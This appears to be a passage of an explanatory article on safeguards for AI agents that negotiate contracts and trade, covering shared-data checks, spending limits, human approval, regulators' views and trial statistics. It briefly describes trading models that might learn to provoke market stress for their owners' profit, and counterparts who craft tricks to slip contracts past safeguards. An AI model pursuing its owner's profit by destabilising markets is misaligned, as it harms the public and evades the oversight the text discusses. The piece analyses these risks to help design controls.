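Outside the laboratory, the check needs a demand forecast, which may be wrong. If an agent proposes a loss-making contract 1% of the time and the check misses one bad contract in ten, 0.1% of contracts lose money, provided the two fail for unrelated reasons. But if both rely on the same outdated cost file, the check misses the contracts that the agent gets wrong, and the rate stays near 1%. A check adds much less protection when it shares the agent's data or runs on the same model, as Anthropic found when it put an AI chief executive in charge of its AI shopkeeper.

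Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested a different safeguard, software that checks each message against the negotiation's rules before the other side receives it. In free conversation, one model reached agreement in about 97% of negotiations and another in 93.3%. With a fixed message format, both reached 100%, and adding the check made the outcomes less variable. But each condition had only 30 negotiations, so the second model's improvement from 28 agreements to 30 could easily be chance, and zero failures in 30 attempts only puts an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate.

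Whether a rule works as theory predicts may also depend on the model it is applied to. The same two models bid in an auction designed so that bidding one's true value is always the best strategy. One model bid its true value in every trial, while the other did so in 3.3% of trials, though its bids were usually close.

Spending limits do not depend on the agent's judgment, but they have to cover total spending as well as each purchase. An agent that signs 400 contracts a day with a limit of $1,000 per contract can still spend $400,000 before anyone reviews the day's work. Suppliers who learn the limit may also split a large sale into several small ones.

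Human approval is the most familiar safeguard and the hardest to scale. Spending only three minutes on each of 100,000 contracts would take 5,000 hours, roughly the working year of three employees. A person cannot approve every order from an agent that places many orders a minute. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that a person in the loop for every action is "unlikely to be realistic", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

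The usual compromise is to require approval only for risky actions. The Financial Stability Board's draft suggests requiring one or two human sign-offs for transactions above a set value and keeping agents from operating payment systems directly. It also advises firms to watch for reviewers who approve everything. But if only 0.4% of an agent's contracts are bad, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.6% of them, so a firm can't tell a careful reviewer from a careless one by a high approval rate. It can test reviewers by adding contracts it knows are bad and counting how many they reject.

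A test can therefore overstate the risk if it uses a bare model, or understate it if it leaves out adversaries. The invented numbers below illustrate both effects for one agent.

| | Loss-making contracts proposed | Share that safeguards catch | Loss-making contracts signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest counterparts | 1% | 95% | 0.05% |
| Counterparts looking for weaknesses | 20% | 80% | 4% |

The safeguards catch a smaller share in the second row because counterparts design their tricks to get past the safeguards. A test of the bare model with honest counterparts would give a rate of 1%. That is 20 times the true rate for a firm that deals only with honest suppliers, and a quarter of the true rate for a firm whose counterparts all look for weaknesses.

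### How authorities and trading desks judge the risk

Financial authorities have mostly described the danger as limited for now but likely to grow. According to Bruce (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded on April 1, 2026, that firms were not yet using agents in ways that threatened the financial system, but that this could change quickly as adoption increased. Canadian authorities held a workshop on the same question in 2025, and OSFI, Canada's banking regulator, reported that most participants agreed AI could increase risks to financial stability unless firms and regulators acted to reduce them.

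Breeden warned in June that trading agents could amplify market swings by behaving identically, and the Bank is studying "kill switches" that would halt agents in an emergency, according to the OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026). A kill switch would not reverse trades that an agent had already made. According to the OECD's entry, no harm had occurred at that point, so the warning is based on how agents might behave.

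Agents could cause trouble even when they make no mistakes from their owners' point of view. The committee had discussed this possibility a year earlier, in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). Trading models might learn that market stress is profitable for their firm and act in ways that make it more likely, according to News Sniffer's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*. Such a model would score very well on a test that measured only its owner's profits.

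By July 2026 the Bank was also emphasizing "a significant increase" in risks to financial stability from cyber and operational weaknesses, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*. We can learn little about this danger from experiments on bargaining and trading, because it comes from attackers who use AI to break into banks' software.

The Financial Stability Board tightened its advice on agents between June and October. In the final version, it recommends clear, risk-based triggers for human approval and closer supervision of higher-risk uses, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). All twelve recommended practices are voluntary.

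Guidance on protecting customers is less advanced. In its June draft, the board warns that AI advisers may recommend products that do not suit a customer's risk tolerance. It also cites guidance on AI by IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority has promised to publish examples of good practice after firms complained that existing guidance was ambiguous, according to Claw Times.

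People in the industry tend to see more benefits, at least while a person remains in charge. GFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms, told the board in July that agents and other recent forms of AI could bring significant benefits. *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents* (Mannix, 2026) describes agents that help human managers analyze investments and risks at scale. In a November interview for *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading* (Lyudvig, 2026), the deputy chief investment officer of the investment firm Acadian explained how his firm combines automated trading with human oversight.

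Few traders seem to expect to be replaced soon. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, November 20, 2026) reports traders saying that the danger of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships would protect their jobs for a while. They have an obvious interest in that forecast, but they also know which parts of the job are done by phone. Retail investors can already use such agents through Robinhood, and most of these investors have no risk department to check an agent's work.

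### Is it enough to beat people?

Some people think an agent is ready for use once it outperforms the staff who do the job now. A firm that rejects a better agent keeps its staff's higher error rate. If a firm's buyers sign loss-making contracts 1% of the time, an agent is an improvement even at 0.42%, the highest rate consistent with the data. Waiting can also do harm. The Financial Stability Board notes in its draft that a financial firm that does not adopt AI may be less able to detect fraud.

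Critics answer that an agent will do more work than the people it replaces. Suppose a company's buyers negotiated 10,000 contracts a year and left 90,000 small suppliers on standard terms, because negotiating with them was not worth a buyer's time. Of the contracts the buyers negotiated, 100, or 1%, were bad. If an agent negotiates all 100,000 and only 0.4% of them are bad, it still signs 400 bad contracts, four times as many as the buyers did.

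This objection is weak by itself because the gains grow too. If the agent saves $20 on each of the 90,000 additional contracts, the firm gains $1.8 million, while the 300 additional bad contracts cost it $150,000 at $500 each. The firm should benefit from the larger scale unless the errors cost much more than $500 each or happen at the same time.

The argument from correlated errors is stronger. A human error rate comes from many people who make different mistakes on different days, while thousands of copies of one model may all make the same mistake within an hour. People also panic and follow one another, as the bubbles in laboratory markets showed, so the right comparison is between a market of agents and a market of people, with the same volume of trade and the same fraudsters. Testing individuals one at a time and averaging their results does not provide that comparison.

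Much of the disagreement comes from who bears the loss. A fund whose agent sells first in a crash may do better than its human competitors while making the crash worse for everyone else. The fund and a regulator could then accept the same measurements and still have good reason to disagree about deploying the agent. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, Breeden wrote that the Bank and its foreign counterparts are developing simulations of how agents could amplify market stress. According to Claw Times, they will also explore how the goals that firms give their agents should take account of public policy.

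Controls designed for people may also fail with agents. The Financial Stability Board's June draft advised firms to adapt their personnel procedures and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The October version dropped this idea and warned that agents "do not reason like humans", as The Express Tribune reported. An agent may immediately carry out a strange order that might make an employee hesitate for fear of losing their job. A firm therefore cannot assume that its old controls are sufficient just because agents make fewer errors on average.

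### What field trials and incident reports could settle

A firm can start with small contracts and raise the size limit as evidence accumulates. In the schedule below, a serious loss means losing the full value of a contract.

| Contracts completed without a serious loss | Upper bound on the rate of serious losses | Next limit per contract | Upper bound on expected loss per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
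| 300 | 1% | $1,000 | $10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $10,000 | $10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $100,000 | $10 |

The schedule limits the expected loss to $10 per contract if the agent handles large contracts as reliably as small ones. That is a big assumption, because a larger contract gives the other side more reason to cheat. The firm should hire people to attack the agent before each increase in the contract size limit, and return to the previous limit after a serious loss.

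To compare the agent with its staff, the firm should randomly assign each supplier to one or the other for the whole trial. If it assigned individual contracts instead, a supplier that had discovered the agent's weakness would deal with the agent only some of the time, and the trial would understate the damage. Both groups' contracts should go through the same controls. Including several models would also show whether those with the best laboratory results lose the least money in practice. If they do, firms can rely more on cheap laboratory experiments. Otherwise, better laboratory results are a poor reason to trust one model with more money than another.

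No single firm can observe errors that strike many firms at once, so regulators would need incident reports to detect them, with the time of each error, the model version and the amount lost. They would also need to know how many decisions the agents had made, since twelve bad trades in ten thousand call for a different response than twelve in ten million. Reports of contracts that a safeguard stopped would also help, because regulators could use them to find a common weakness before anyone loses money.

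Severe market stress is so rare that authorities will learn little about it for years, even from good records. If five years pass without a crisis caused by agents, the 95% upper bound on the rate is still about 0.6 a year, or one crisis every 20 months. Until there is a longer record, authorities will have to rely on simulations, which are only as reliable as their assumptions about how different agents react to one another.
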